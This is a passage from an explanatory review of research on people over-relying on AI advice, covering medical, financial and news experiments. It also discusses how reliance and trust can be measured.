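Shaw doesn't think cognitive surrender is always a mistake. In an interview for *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to "cognitive surrender," study finds* (Dolan, 2026), Shaw said that surrender can make people faster and more accurate, but that it is important to know when the AI has taken over the thinking.

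### Giving up "I don't know"

Shaw and Nave measured whether people were right or wrong. But people can also decide they don't know enough to answer, as the person with the rash would by leaving it alone until the appointment. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested whether AI advice makes people less willing to do this.

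In five experiments, 3,132 people were asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose details that rarely appear in writing, and the model, Step 3.5 Flash, got them wrong almost every time. Some participants could ask it for advice, and others had no AI. In some groups, people gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one, and neither gained nor lost if they declined.

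| How people got the AI's advice | Declined to answer, no AI | Declined to answer, with AI |
|---|---|---|
| On request, from a live model | 36% | 6% |
| On request, from recorded answers | 44% | 3% |
| On request, with confidence ratings | 17% | 1% |
| The same, with money at stake | 21% | 2% |
| On request, no confidence ratings | 32% | 2% |
| The same, with reminders of the money at stake | 41% | 8% |
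| Shown automatically | 35% | 1% |
| The same, with reminders of the money at stake | 39% | 7% |

The advice had about the same effect whether or not people asked for it (last two rows). This matters because many people now see AI answers without asking for them, for example in summaries above search results.

With no money at stake, people with AI got 9.2% of the questions right, while people without it got 27.5% right. Those with AI answered more questions but got fewer right, so the AI's answers must have replaced some that people would have got right alone.

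Average confidence was 75.9 out of 100 with AI and 29.6 without it. People without AI declined to answer more often and presumably felt unsure when they did, but this explains little of the gap. Even if they had rated their confidence at zero every time they declined, their confidence in the remaining answers would have averaged only about 36.

When money was at stake, people asked for less advice, and those with AI got more questions right but still did badly. In the experiment with reminders and advice on request, people with AI would have lost about 36 cents on average over the six questions, compared with about 3 cents for people without it.

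Marcoccia and colleagues argue that people weren't sensibly delegating to a reliable tool, because the advice was nearly always wrong. But the participants didn't know that. AI models can answer many questions about films, so people could have expected an answer about a football kit to be right. The experiments show that deferring to the AI usually led to wrong answers, but not that it was unreasonable given what people knew.

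### Learning from an assistant that is always wrong

People might learn from experience that an AI's advice is bad, even if they can't tell from a single answer. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested this with questions about physics, probability, logic and facts, each with two possible answers. Participants answered 30 questions alone, then discussed five of them with an AI, which tried to persuade them of an answer the researchers had chosen.

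In the first three experiments, the participants were psychology students. The AI argued for the right answer in all of the first four conversations with some students, and for the wrong answer in all four with others. In the fifth conversation, it always disagreed with the student. Some students learned the correct answer after each conversation, and others got no feedback.

The first two experiments ended with a question that the student was unsure about. The AI argued for the right answer with about half of the students and for the wrong answer with the others. The third experiment ended with a question that the student had answered correctly with about 95% confidence, so the AI always argued for the wrong answer.

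| Final question | AI persuaded the student after being right four times | AI persuaded the student after being wrong four times |
|---|---|---|
| Student unsure, with feedback | 95% | 61% |
| Student unsure, no feedback | 90% | 89% |
| Student confident and correct, with feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Student confident and correct, no feedback | 38% | 48% |

Without feedback, an AI that had been wrong four times was about as persuasive as one that had been right four times (38% versus 48%, not a statistically significant difference). With feedback, students learned to resist the bad AI, but not completely. It still persuaded 61% of the unsure students, who were so unsure that about 40% would have been expected to switch by chance.

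Students may also have followed the AI despite suspecting it was unreliable. In the second experiment, which gave no feedback, students rated the always-wrong AI as making more errors than the always-right one (4.0 compared with 3.0 on a seven-point scale), but the always-wrong AI persuaded them just as often. Similarly, people in surveys express doubts about chatbots and still use them. However, the students rated the AI only after all five conversations, so they may not have had the same doubts while deciding.

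These persuasion rates are probably higher than those for an ordinary chatbot's mistakes, because the researchers told the AI to be as persuasive as possible and allowed it to make things up. A chatbot that misdiagnoses a rash usually hasn't been told to defend its answer.

People often get worse feedback on AI advice outside the laboratory. Someone who leaves a partner on a chatbot's advice never finds out what would have happened if they had stayed. Feedback can also mislead people. Someone whose ringworm looks better after using a steroid cream will think the chatbot was right to recommend it.

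### Fluent wording

People may treat a well-written answer as a sign that its author knows the subject. That is often reasonable when the author is a person, because someone who knows little about skin conditions would struggle to write three clear paragraphs about dermatitis. But a language model can write equally clear paragraphs whether it is right or wrong.

The best evidence on wording comes from *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), which varied the length and wording of AI explanations. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. People were less confident when the explanation included "I am not sure", so they do pay attention to expressions of doubt.

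In the third experiment by Jones and colleagues, some students had a conversation with the AI, and others saw only a one-line message stating its answer. Conversations persuaded 42% of students on the final question, and one-line messages persuaded 17%. This shows that people don't just adopt any answer labelled as coming from an AI. But the conversations also contained arguments, replies to objections and flattery, so fluent wording can't explain all of the difference.

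### The effort of checking

People may accept a wrong answer because they decide that checking it isn't worth the time. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) tested this in five experiments. People over-relied on the AI more when the task was harder, and less when the AI's explanation made its mistakes easier to see or when a correct answer paid more. This is good evidence that people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit, though the experiments were done before most people had used a chatbot.

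Making AI answers easier to check doesn't fully prevent over-reliance. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), 87% of participants used at least one of the fact-checking tools they had, but some over-reliance remained, partly because some people checked a chatbot's answer by asking the same chatbot.

An AI's explanation of its answer can also be a poor substitute for checking the answer. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) compared people who had only the source document with people who also had an AI-written explanation of the answer. The explanation made people rely on the answers more and trust the AI more. The researchers suggest this could become a cycle, in which people who trust the AI more examine its answers less critically, accept more of them, and conclude that it must be accurate.

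### Too little knowledge to check with

Someone may be willing to check an answer but know too little to do it well. A person with a rash could look up photographs of dermatitis and ringworm and still not know which one they have.

Jones and colleagues found that an AI could more easily persuade people of a false answer if they were unsure of their own. When people were 50% confident in their first answer, the AI was about equally persuasive whether it was right or wrong. When they were 90% confident, it was about 17 percentage points more persuasive when it was right. Most of this difference came from people who were confident and correct, and so had good reasons to resist a false claim.

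Confidence is only a rough measure of knowledge, and teaching some participants more than others would have been a stronger test. Still, the result is worrying because people mostly ask chatbots about things they don't know.

### Confidence borrowed from the answer

People can also feel that they know something when they have only read an AI's answer. People in Shaw and Nave's first experiment rated their confidence at 77% with access to the chatbot and 65% without it, even though the chatbot was wrong about half the time. Their confidence didn't fall noticeably when it gave them more wrong answers.

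The film experiments isolate this better, because the AI gave people almost no correct information that could have justified their higher confidence. But they don't show that confidence caused people to accept the answers, since people may have decided to accept an answer first and then felt confident about it.

*Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* measured confidence before and after people took advice. In one experiment, 300 people planned four events, such as a camping trip, and about half of them, chosen at random, got AI advice for two of the events. People who got advice became more confident in the AI. The study also concludes that the advice increased people's confidence in themselves, but this is less clear, because average self-confidence after the task was about the same in both groups.

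AI advice weakened the link between people's confidence before and after planning, though the statistical evidence for this was fairly weak (p = 0.042). People who started out unsure may have gained some confidence, while those who started out sure may have lost some. There was no sign that the advice changed people's self-confidence about a later event that they planned without AI.

People who saw the AI's advice were also slightly less likely to think of steps it left out. The researchers had secretly removed three important steps from each AI plan. People who saw the AI's plan included 18% of those steps, compared with 25% for people who planned alone. People with AI still made more complete plans overall, covering 56% of the steps in a model answer, compared with 44%.

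Missing information is particularly hard to notice because there is no false statement to check. If a chatbot describes dermatitis accurately but never mentions that the rash could be ringworm, a person who checks what it said will find no errors.

### Do planted errors exaggerate the problem?

One objection is that the chatbots in these experiments were wrong far more often than real ones are. They were wrong about half the time in the puzzle experiments and nearly all the time in the film experiments. When Marcoccia and colleagues tried their six questions on GPT-5.5, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all three got the hardest one wrong but often got the others right.

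The objection is correct about how often people will meet a wrong answer. With the accuracy figures from Shaw and Nave's first experiment, we can estimate how reliable a chatbot has to be before access to it helps people overall. If it is right on a share *q* of puzzles, and people respond to right and wrong answers as they did in the experiment, then their accuracy is:

**accuracy with chatbot = *q* × 71.0% + (1 − *q*) × 31.5%**

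People got 45.8% of the puzzles right alone. With the chatbot, they would do better than that if it were right more than about 36% of the time, and they would get 69% right if it were right 95% of the time. People who had payment and feedback did better alone than those who did not, so the chatbot would have to be right about 53% of the time to help them. By these estimates, a chatbot as accurate as current ones would improve most people's answers to puzzles like these.

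The experiments were mainly designed to measure what people do when an answer is wrong, and that still matters when models make fewer mistakes. If a chatbot gets 5 puzzles in 100 wrong and people follow 80% of its wrong answers, they will still follow 4 of those 5.

The 80% figure may not apply to everyday questions. It could be too high because the researchers chose tempting errors and little was at stake, or too low because frequent errors gave participants many chances to become suspicious. Marcoccia and colleagues say that nobody has tested whether people give up "I don't know" answers to the same extent when the AI is usually right.

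### Why rarer errors can mean less checking

As a chatbot gets better, each check is less likely to find anything. A person who weighs the effort against the benefit would check an answer when

**chance the answer is wrong × chance that checking catches the error × loss from acting on it > cost of checking**

Suppose acting on a wrong answer costs £100, checking catches half of all errors, and each check takes £5 worth of time. Someone who knows all this would check answers when more than 10% of them are wrong.

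| Answers that are wrong | Benefit of checking | Does the person check? | Wrong answers acted on, per 100 answers | Average cost per answer, including checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | £10.00 | Yes | 10 | £15.00 |
| 11% | £5.50 | Yes | 5.5 | £10.50 |
| 9% | £4.50 | No | 9 | £9.00 |
| 2% | £1.00 | No | 2 | £2.00 |

When the AI's error rate falls from 11% to 9%, the person stops checking and acts on more wrong answers than before. They are still slightly better off because they no longer spend time on checks. Further drops in the error rate reduce the harm, but the person acts on every error that remains.

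Jones and colleagues' results support the idea that people are less cautious with an AI that has a good record. When students received feedback, an AI that had been right four times was far better at talking them out of a correct answer than one that had been wrong four times. In a fourth experiment, with members of the public and GPT-5, the AI persuaded 90% of people after four correct answers and 55% after two correct and two wrong. But a good record made no difference to students who received no feedback, so improvements in AI may make people less cautious only if people notice the improvements.

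Checking less is reasonable if errors are equally rare on every kind of question, but they may not be. If a chatbot gets 2% of all health questions wrong but 20% of questions about rashes, someone who knows only the overall rate would underestimate the value of checking an answer about their rash. They would skip a £5 check because they thought it was worth £1, when it was actually worth £10.

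## What does following convenient advice cost, at once and over time?

Acting on an unchecked wrong answer can do immediate harm. If the rash is ringworm, the steroid cream gives the fungus weeks to spread. People can also miss out on better advice because they never call the doctor once the chatbot seems to have answered their question. If they ask a chatbot about everything for years, they may become less able or less willing to manage without it.

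Whether each of these leaves the person worse off depends on what they would otherwise have done. At eleven at night, they would probably have searched the web, guessed or done nothing.

### Self-diagnosis with and without a chatbot

The most useful trial on this point compared chatbots with whatever people normally use at home. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, recruited 1,298 UK adults between August and October 2024. Participants read medical scenarios written as if they were the patient, about illnesses ranging from a common cold to bleeding around the brain. They named the conditions they thought relevant and chose a level of care, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance. Three doctors had agreed on the right level of care for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

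The researchers randomly assigned some participants to a control group, who mostly used search engines or went straight to sites they trusted, such as the NHS website. The others used one of three chatbots: GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the chatbots.

| Model | Named a relevant condition when given the full scenario | Mentioned one while talking to a participant | Chose the right level of care when given the full scenario |
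|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

People using these chatbots named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high. If chatbot users named one a third of the time, the control group's rate would be about 47%.

The two groups were about equally good at choosing a level of care. Around 43% of all answers were right, compared with 20% for random guessing, and both groups tended to underestimate how serious the problem was.

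Using a chatbot instead of a web search made people worse at identifying the cause of their symptoms, but not measurably worse at deciding what to do about them. The decision usually matters more, because someone who goes to hospital with gallstones, thinking they have an ulcer, will still see a doctor who can correct the mistake. But most people in both groups chose the wrong level of care, so neither a chatbot nor a search engine was a good substitute for a doctor's judgment.

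### How right answers got lost

The chatbots did much worse in conversation partly because people left out necessary information. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16 of them, the participant's first message was incomplete, and only 7 of those 16 mentioned more symptoms later.

Participants failed to use much of what the chatbots got right. The chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations, but only about half as many final answers included one. A chatbot suggested an average of 2.21 conditions, of which 34% were right. Participants listed an average of 1.33, of which 39% were right, so they did little better than picking at random from the chatbot's suggestions.

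Over-reliance only partly explains this, because many people dropped a correct suggestion. The chatbots' answers were also partly to blame. Two participants described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words, but the chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

### Newer trials, including some that found benefits

All three models are now old. Newer models have more medical knowledge, but that alone can't improve the first column of the table much, because the old models already named a relevant condition about 95% of the time. Asking patients better questions might help more, since a doctor doesn't rely on patients to know which symptoms matter.

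Breda, Yousif and colleagues at Google (2026) tested this in *SymptomAI* with 13,917 people who described their own symptoms to an AI in the Fitbit app. They randomly assigned each person to one of five versions of the AI. One let the user lead the conversation, as most chatbots do, and the other four asked follow-up questions. The versions that asked questions were about 28% more accurate on average, counting an answer as accurate if its list of up to five diagnoses included the right one.

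For 517 people who had received a diagnosis from a healthcare provider, the researchers compared the AI's list with lists by clinicians who had read the same conversation. The AI was right more often (odds ratio 2.56), but the clinicians couldn't examine the patients or ask their own questions.

However, Breda and colleagues measured what the AI concluded, not what users believed or did afterwards. In the Oxford trial, about half the right suggestions were lost at that later stage. All five groups in Breda's study used AI, so it can't show whether people were better off than they would have been without it.

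A trial with medical students found a large benefit from using AI. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, 34 students with a language model got 77.5% of diagnoses right, while 34 without one got 32.4%. In a case of granulomatosis with polyangiitis, a rare inflammation of the blood vessels, 85.3% of the students with AI chose the right diagnosis and none of the others did. Medical students probably know better than most people which details to mention and which suggestions to discard, so the result may not apply to the public.

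A much larger trial could help settle this. *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China* enrolled 6,360 people and finished in July 2025. According to its listing on Veeva, it compared people using DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot, with people using a search engine, and with their own first guess. The first guess is useful because it shows what someone would have believed without help.

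### Too little care and too much

One of the Oxford trial's researchers writes in Gavi's *Why AI health chatbots won't make you better at diagnosing yourself* that studies of newer systems suggest the same problems remain in triage, or deciding how urgently someone needs care. Ramaswamy and colleagues (2026) gave ChatGPT Health 60 written cases in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*. *CARE-Bench* (2026), a later paper on testing triage advice, reports that in that test ChatGPT Health recommended too little care for 51.6% of the clear emergencies and too much for 64.8% of the cases that people could have managed at home.

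These percentages describe answers to written cases, where no patient could ask a second question or ignore the advice. There is also a dispute about how much of the failure comes from the test. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) attributes part of it to the test's format. The title of an earlier version attributed the failure to the format and "not model capability".

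Even if the error rates are roughly right, the harm depends on what the person would have done without the advice. Someone with chest pain who was already going to stay at home is no worse off when a chatbot tells them to stay there, but someone who was about to call an ambulance could die. Overly cautious advice wastes time and money, but it sends people to professionals instead of encouraging the more convenient choice.

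### Financial losses that nobody notices

Bad financial advice can go unnoticed for much longer than bad advice about a rash, which the patient can see spreading. In Live Science's *AI is giving people bad money advice*, the finance professor Pawan Jain gives the example of Suzy, a 63-year-old who asks a chatbot when to claim her state pension and how to draw on her savings. It tells her to claim now and to convert some of her retirement savings to another type of account. But it may have ignored her younger husband's poor health, which could change the best time to claim. The conversion could also raise her Medicare premiums two years later, and she may never connect the increase to the advice.

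Economists call this kind of advice a credence good, meaning something whose quality the buyer often can't judge even after using it. Suzy can see how much pension she receives, but not how much she would have received by waiting.

A loss can also be too small to notice at first. Suppose someone puts £20,000 into a fund that a chatbot suggests. The fund grows by 4% a year after fees, while a cheaper fund with the same investments would have grown by 5%. After one year they are £200 behind, which is easy to miss because the value of an investment that size often changes by more than that in a week. After 20 years they have about £43,800 instead of £53,100. They may well still think the advice was good, because their savings have more than doubled.

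Jain reports that in a 2025 survey of 2,000 US adults, 19% said they had lost more than $100 by following a chatbot's financial advice. Among Gen Z investors, the figure was 27%. The survey came from Pearl.com, a professional services platform with a commercial interest in people doubting AI advice. The 19% is also hard to reconcile with Gallup's poll, in which only about 14% of US adults had used AI for financial guidance in the past year. Either Pearl.com's respondents used AI far more than the public does, or the 19% refers to a narrower group or a longer period.

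Jain thinks the survey probably undercounts losses because people can report only the ones they notice. That is true of mistakes like Suzy's, but people can also blame a chatbot for a loss that followed reasonable advice, since sound investments sometimes lose money. We can't tell from the survey whether AI made anyone poorer without knowing how many people lost $100 on a human adviser's recommendation or on their own hunch.

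### The professional who never gets a call

Jain worries most that Suzy never calls a financial planner. An obviously bad answer would have sent her to one, but a fluent answer with a hidden mistake makes her feel she doesn't need one. If Jain is right, a chatbot that makes fewer obvious mistakes could keep people away from professionals for longer, even as its advice improves.

This is an argument rather than a finding, and it applies only to people who would otherwise have called an adviser. About three-quarters of US adults didn't use a financial adviser in the past year, so many people like Suzy would have relied on their own guess or a relative's. A chatbot may well be better than that guess, particularly on routine matters such as how compound interest works, which Jain thinks it explains well. People lose out if they would otherwise have paid for advice on something rare and irreversible,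 such as a divorce settlement.

AI seems to replace professionals for some people. In the West Health-Gallup survey, 14% of recent users said they had skipped a visit, but nobody followed up to see whether they were harmed.

### Worse at judging news after a month

Following AI advice may also weaken people's skills, even if every answer is right. Conner-Simons, in *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news*, describes an MIT study in which, over four weeks, 67 people judged whether news items, each a headline with an image, were real or fake. They were 21% more accurate when a chatbot helped them. But by the fourth week, their accuracy on new items without the chatbot was 15 percentage points lower than before the study. About a quarter of participants felt they were getting better at telling real news from fake.

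The natural explanation for the fall in accuracy is that people lose a skill when they stop practising it. But they could also have got bored, or the later items could have been harder, which is a real possibility with a pool of only about 50. Ruling out these other explanations would take a second group that judged the same items for four weeks without AI, and Conner-Simons does not describe one.

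Even if the chatbot did cause the drop, the harm depends on how often people have to manage without one, or get a wrong answer they can no longer recognise as wrong. Someone who always checks the news with an accurate chatbot is better informed than before, just as a driver with satellite navigation arrives on time despite a poor sense of direction.

### Two weeks without AI

*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence on long-term use. The researchers recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and randomly assigned them to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. A browser extension blocked more than 30 assistants.

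After giving up AI for two weeks, people were 0.10 standard deviations less lonely than the control group (p = 0.03). This small effect would move someone from the 50th percentile of loneliness to about the 46th if scores followed a bell curve. The people who gave up AI also saw more people in person and felt better supported. Two weeks after the experiment ended, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations.

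Productivity was the most frequent use of ChatGPT for 84% of participants, and only about 3% of the conversations collected were about relationships or personal reflection. Zhao and colleagues suggest that needing a recipe or an idea for work often gives people a reason to talk to someone, and that a chatbot removes that reason. In their written answers, about 8% of the people who gave up AI for two weeks said they had asked others for help they would otherwise have sought from AI. However, 42% reported little or no change in their social lives.

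There was no clear effect on people's mood, general well-being or working hours. This roughly agrees with the AI Security Institute trial, which found no lasting effect of personal advice on well-being.

At the follow-up, people who had given up AI for two weeks also felt more competent and more in control of their lives, by about 0.18 standard deviations each. That could mean AI had been undermining their confidence, but the difference hadn't appeared by the end of the two weeks. The researchers measured how competent people felt, not whether they had become better at anything.

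There are reasons to be careful with these results. The researchers planned the experiment to detect effects of 0.3 standard deviations or more, so an effect of 0.10 is near the limit of what it could find. Participants knew which group they were in, and 86% of the two-week group completed the final survey, compared with 74% of the control group. Adjusting for the dropouts gave similar results, but no adjustment can fully make up for missing participants.

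Everyone in the study had also agreed to give up AI for $40 a week. The study therefore probably left out the people most likely to be trapped, those who felt they couldn't cope without AI.

### Asking to be told what to do

If people were losing the ability or the will to decide for themselves, they might ask AI to make more of their decisions. Cheng, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Oracles*, looked for this in 140,834 messages that 52 people sent to ChatGPT or Claude between December 2022 and August 2026. They used an AI model to pick out personal questions and separate requests for a verdict, such as "Was my manager unfair to criticize me?", from requests for help thinking the question through.

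Among personal questions, the odds that a given person asked for a verdict rose by about 40% a year, so someone who asked for one in half of their personal questions would do so in about 58% a year later. But requests for verdicts didn't clearly grow as a share of all messages (odds ratio 1.09 a year, p = 0.24), partly because people asked for less help writing personal messages, which the researchers also counted as handing over a judgment. The number of requests for verdicts still more than doubled each year because the total number of messages people sent about doubled.

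These trends could reflect growing dependence, or people using a product more as it improves. Cheng and colleagues could see what people asked, but not whether they followed the answers or became worse at making decisions. Their older public dataset, covering April 2023 to May 2024, showed no overall rise.

After seeing an analysis of their own messages, 23 of the 52 participants said they used AI more than they would like, 25 said they used it about the right amount and 4 said they used it less than they would like. Many hadn't realised how often they asked AI what to think or do. The researchers had selected people who regularly used AI for personal questions, so these proportions don't apply to users in general. One participant described handing decisions to AI when under stress and making them alone again once life returned to normal.

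Flattery could make a chatbot harder to give up. Cheng and colleagues cite earlier research in which people who discussed a personal conflict with a flattering chatbot became less willing to apologise or repair the relationship. Someone who falls out with friends this way might then need the chatbot more.

Researchers tested whether flattery changes how people use AI by analysing a three-week experiment that had randomly assigned 1,015 people to a chatbot that flattered them, challenged them, or did neither. Requests for verdicts made up 5.4% of messages to the flattering chatbot, 5.5% to the challenging one, and 4.4% to the neutral one, so flattery wasn't the only thing that raised them. The differences didn't grow over the three weeks, although they should have if flattery were making people steadily more dependent.

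### A loop that teenagers described

The fullest account of how people could become trapped comes from Gong and Li (2026), in *The adaptive ecological trap*. They interviewed 38 secondary school students in central China who used AI heavily and showed signs of depending on it. From the interviews, they proposed a loop with four steps:

1. A teenager has a need that the people around them don't meet. One boy was bad at physics but feared that his teacher would call him stupid if he asked for help.
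2. The teenager uses AI as a substitute, for schoolwork or for company.
3. Their skills or relationships weaken because they get less practice. One student had AI do most of the work on his essays and felt that his own writing was getting worse.
4. The weaker skills or relationships leave a larger need, and the teenager turns to AI again.

One girl stayed up late talking to AI, was too tired to follow her lessons, and did badly in her exams. Her parents took away her phone, and they argued fiercely. She felt lonelier at home than before, which made her want to confide in AI even more.

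Gong and Li warn that the interviews show the order in which students believe things happened, not whether one thing caused another. The girl might have done badly and argued with her parents even without AI, and she might have used it because she was already unhappy.

The selection of students may also make the loop look more common than it is. Teachers nominated students who seemed dependent, and the researchers kept those who answered yes to at least four of six questions. One question was whether AI had lowered their grades or cut into their time with friends and family, so students who already believed AI had harmed them were more likely to qualify. The study left out anyone who had used AI through a lonely term and then made friends. Gong and Li themselves cite a meta-analysis in which chatbots reduced depression and anxiety in adolescents and young adults.

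### Is it a trap?

For the loop to exist, each step has to cause the next, and the evidence gets weaker further round.

| Step | Best evidence | What kind of evidence it is |
|---|---|---|
| An unmet need leads people to AI | The experiments by So and colleagues on embarrassing problems | Randomised, but mostly about imagined problems |
| Using AI reduces contact with other people | Zhao and colleagues | Randomised, with small effects |
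| Using AI weakens skills | The MIT study described by Conner-Simons | A before-and-after comparison of 67 people |
| Weaker skills or relationships lead to more use of AI | Gong and Li | Interviews with students chosen for dependence |

The last step would make the loss self-reinforcing. The closest thing to an experimental test of it is how much people in the deactivation experiment used AI once they were allowed to again. If having more company reduces the need for AI, they should have gone back to using less of it. They reported using it less than the control group, but the ChatGPT records that some of them shared showed no significant difference. Any drop in use could also have come from two weeks away breaking a habit, without any change in their need for AI.

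Another result of the experiment doesn't fit well with the idea of a loop. People who used AI for longer each day didn't benefit more from stopping, though they should have if more use does more damage. People with older ChatGPT accounts did benefit more, which suggests that any damage builds up over months or years. But the researchers couldn't randomly assign account age, so early adopters may have benefited more for some other reason.

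Even if every step is real, the loop may not trap anyone. Suppose someone starts asking AI ten questions a week, and the skills they lose as a result lead them to ask two more. Those two lead to another 0.4, and so on. If each round adds a fraction *r* of the one before, and *r* is less than 1, their use settles at:

**eventual use = starting use ÷ (1 − *r*)**

If *r* is 0.2, they end up asking 12.5 questions a week, too few to count as a trap, and if it is 0.8, they ask 50. Their use keeps growing only if *r* is 1 or more, in which case it grows until something else stops it, such as running out of time. None of these studies estimated anything like *r*.

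The evidence therefore better supports smaller harms that don't reinforce themselves, such as understanding an illness less well than after a web search, or seeing slightly less of other people. It doesn't support calling AI advice a self-reinforcing trap, at least for most users. Some people may still be caught in a loop like the one the girl described, but an average over 625 volunteers who were willing to stop would probably not show them.

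## How can a mismatch between trust and reliance be measured?

To show that someone relies on a chatbot more than they trust it, researchers have to measure how much the person trusts the chatbot and a professional, and how often the person acts on each one's advice. To show that the reliance is a mistake, they also need to know whether the advice was right. Most of the studies described so far measured only some of these things.

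### Why one number is not enough

Suppose Clara and Dan each ask a chatbot 100 questions, and it gets 80 right and 20 wrong. Both follow 80 of the answers. Clara follows the 80 right ones, while Dan follows 60 right ones and all 20 wrong ones. Their overall following rates are the same, so researchers need to split the rate in two:

**following rate for right advice = right answers followed ÷ right answers received**

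**following rate for wrong advice = wrong answers followed ÷ wrong answers received**

Clara accepts 100% of the AI's right answers and 0% of its wrong ones, while Dan accepts 75% of the right answers and 100% of the wrong ones. Over-reliance is the share of wrong answers that a person accepts, and under-reliance is the share of right answers that they reject, which is 25% for Dan.

Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 13 reported over-reliance but only 8 reported under-reliance. Someone who ignored every answer from the AI would get a perfect score in an experiment that measured only over-reliance.

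A single trust score has a similar weakness, because a trust-reliance gap is relative to another adviser. Researchers need two differences:

**trust difference = trust in the professional − trust in the chatbot**

**reliance difference = times the person acted on the chatbot's advice − times they acted on the professional's**

A person has a gap if both differences are above zero. All four numbers must come from the same person and cover the same kind of question over the same period. Recording how many questions the person asked each adviser also helps separate asking often from following the advice often.

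### What the person would have answered alone

Following rates can also make advice look more influential than it was. Suppose a chatbot gives someone 80 right answers, and they already knew 60 of them. If they accept those 60 and 5 of the others, their following rate for right advice is 81%, but the chatbot changed their mind on only 5 of the 20 questions they didn't already know the answer to.

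Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, dealt with this by asking people for an answer before showing them the AI's. They then calculated two shares, which they called relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance. Plainer names are the correction share and the retention share:

**correction share = cases where the person switched to the right answer ÷ all cases where the person was first wrong and the AI was right**

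**retention share = cases where the person kept the right answer ÷ all cases where the person was first right and the AI was wrong**

If someone thinks their rash is dermatitis and a chatbot correctly tells them it is ringworm, switching raises their correction share. If they correctly think it is ringworm and the chatbot says dermatitis, sticking with ringworm raises their retention share.

Both shares leave out cases where the person and the AI agreed from the start, because nobody can tell whether the person relied on the AI or on their own judgment. They therefore exclude errors the person would have made anyway, as the stricter definition of over-reliance does, so they are better for measuring how much the advice changed people's answers than for counting all the bad decisions that followed it.

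Schemmer and colleagues tested the measures with 199 people, who judged whether each of 16 hotel reviews was genuine or fake. Everyone saw the AI's verdict after giving their own. About half also saw an explanation that highlighted the words that had most influenced the AI.

| | Verdict only | Verdict and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Correction share | 29.6% | 38.9% |
| Retention share | 71.9% | 69.5% |
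| Trust in the AI, from 1 to 7 | 4.45 | 4.40 |

People who saw explanations corrected more of their mistakes than people who didn't, although the evidence for this was borderline (p = 0.05). Both groups trusted the AI about as much, so a researcher who measured only trust would have concluded that the explanations made no difference. Under-reliance was the bigger problem in both groups, because people rejected most of the correct advice that contradicted them.

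Reporting only one of the two shares can be misleading. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples raised the correction share but lowered the retention share. A single combined score can also mislead. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised overall appropriate reliance by 2 to 4 percentage points, but people were no better at rejecting wrong advice (40.0% without explanations, 37.7% with them).

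### Two very different pictures of over-reliance

In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) analysed ten datasets with over 41,000 decisions on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting fake videos. People switched to the AI's answer in only 34% of cases where it was right and they were wrong, and kept their own answer in 80% of cases where they were right and it was wrong.

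This seems to conflict with Shaw and Nave's puzzle experiment, in which people followed about 80% of the wrong AI answers they looked at. But many of those people would have been wrong without the AI.

Shaw and Nave didn't ask for a first answer, but we can estimate the two shares by comparing people who had the chatbot with people who worked alone. Berger and colleagues did something similar for datasets without first answers. The estimates are:

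**correction share ≈ (accuracy with right advice − accuracy alone) ÷ (100% − accuracy alone)**

**retention share ≈ accuracy with wrong advice ÷ accuracy alone**

For the puzzle experiment, the correction share is (71.0 − 45.8) ÷ (100 − 45.8), or about 46%, and the retention share is 31.5 ÷ 45.8, or about 69%. So when the chatbot was wrong, people lost about 31% of the answers they would otherwise have got right, much less than 80%. This estimate includes puzzles on which people never opened the chatbot, and it assumes that wrong advice never led anyone to the right answer.

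Experiments that ask people for their own answer before showing them the AI's advice may underestimate how much chatbots influence people in everyday use. People may be reluctant to change an answer once they have committed to it, and someone asking a chatbot about a rash rarely writes down a diagnosis first.

### Separating discernment from willingness to follow

A person can follow a lot of wrong advice because they can't tell it from right advice, or because they are willing to follow almost anything. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out a signal from noise, gives each of these its own number:

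**discrimination (d′) = z(following rate for right advice) − z(following rate for wrong advice)**

**bias (c) = −½ × [z(following rate for right advice) + z(following rate for wrong advice)]**

Here *z* converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. A d′ of zero means the person follows right and wrong advice equally often, and a higher d′ means they are better at telling the two apart. A negative c means they lean towards following advice, and a positive c towards rejecting it.

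In *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots*, for example, Wadhwa, Vashistha and Jain (2026) interviewed 61 women health workers who provide basic care in villages in Rajasthan, India. None had used an AI chatbot of this kind before. The researchers showed them pictures of chatbot conversations and asked whether they would follow the advice. Some of the conversations covered routine questions, such as when to give a baby the BCG vaccine against tuberculosis. The researchers had put an error in about half the chatbot's answers.

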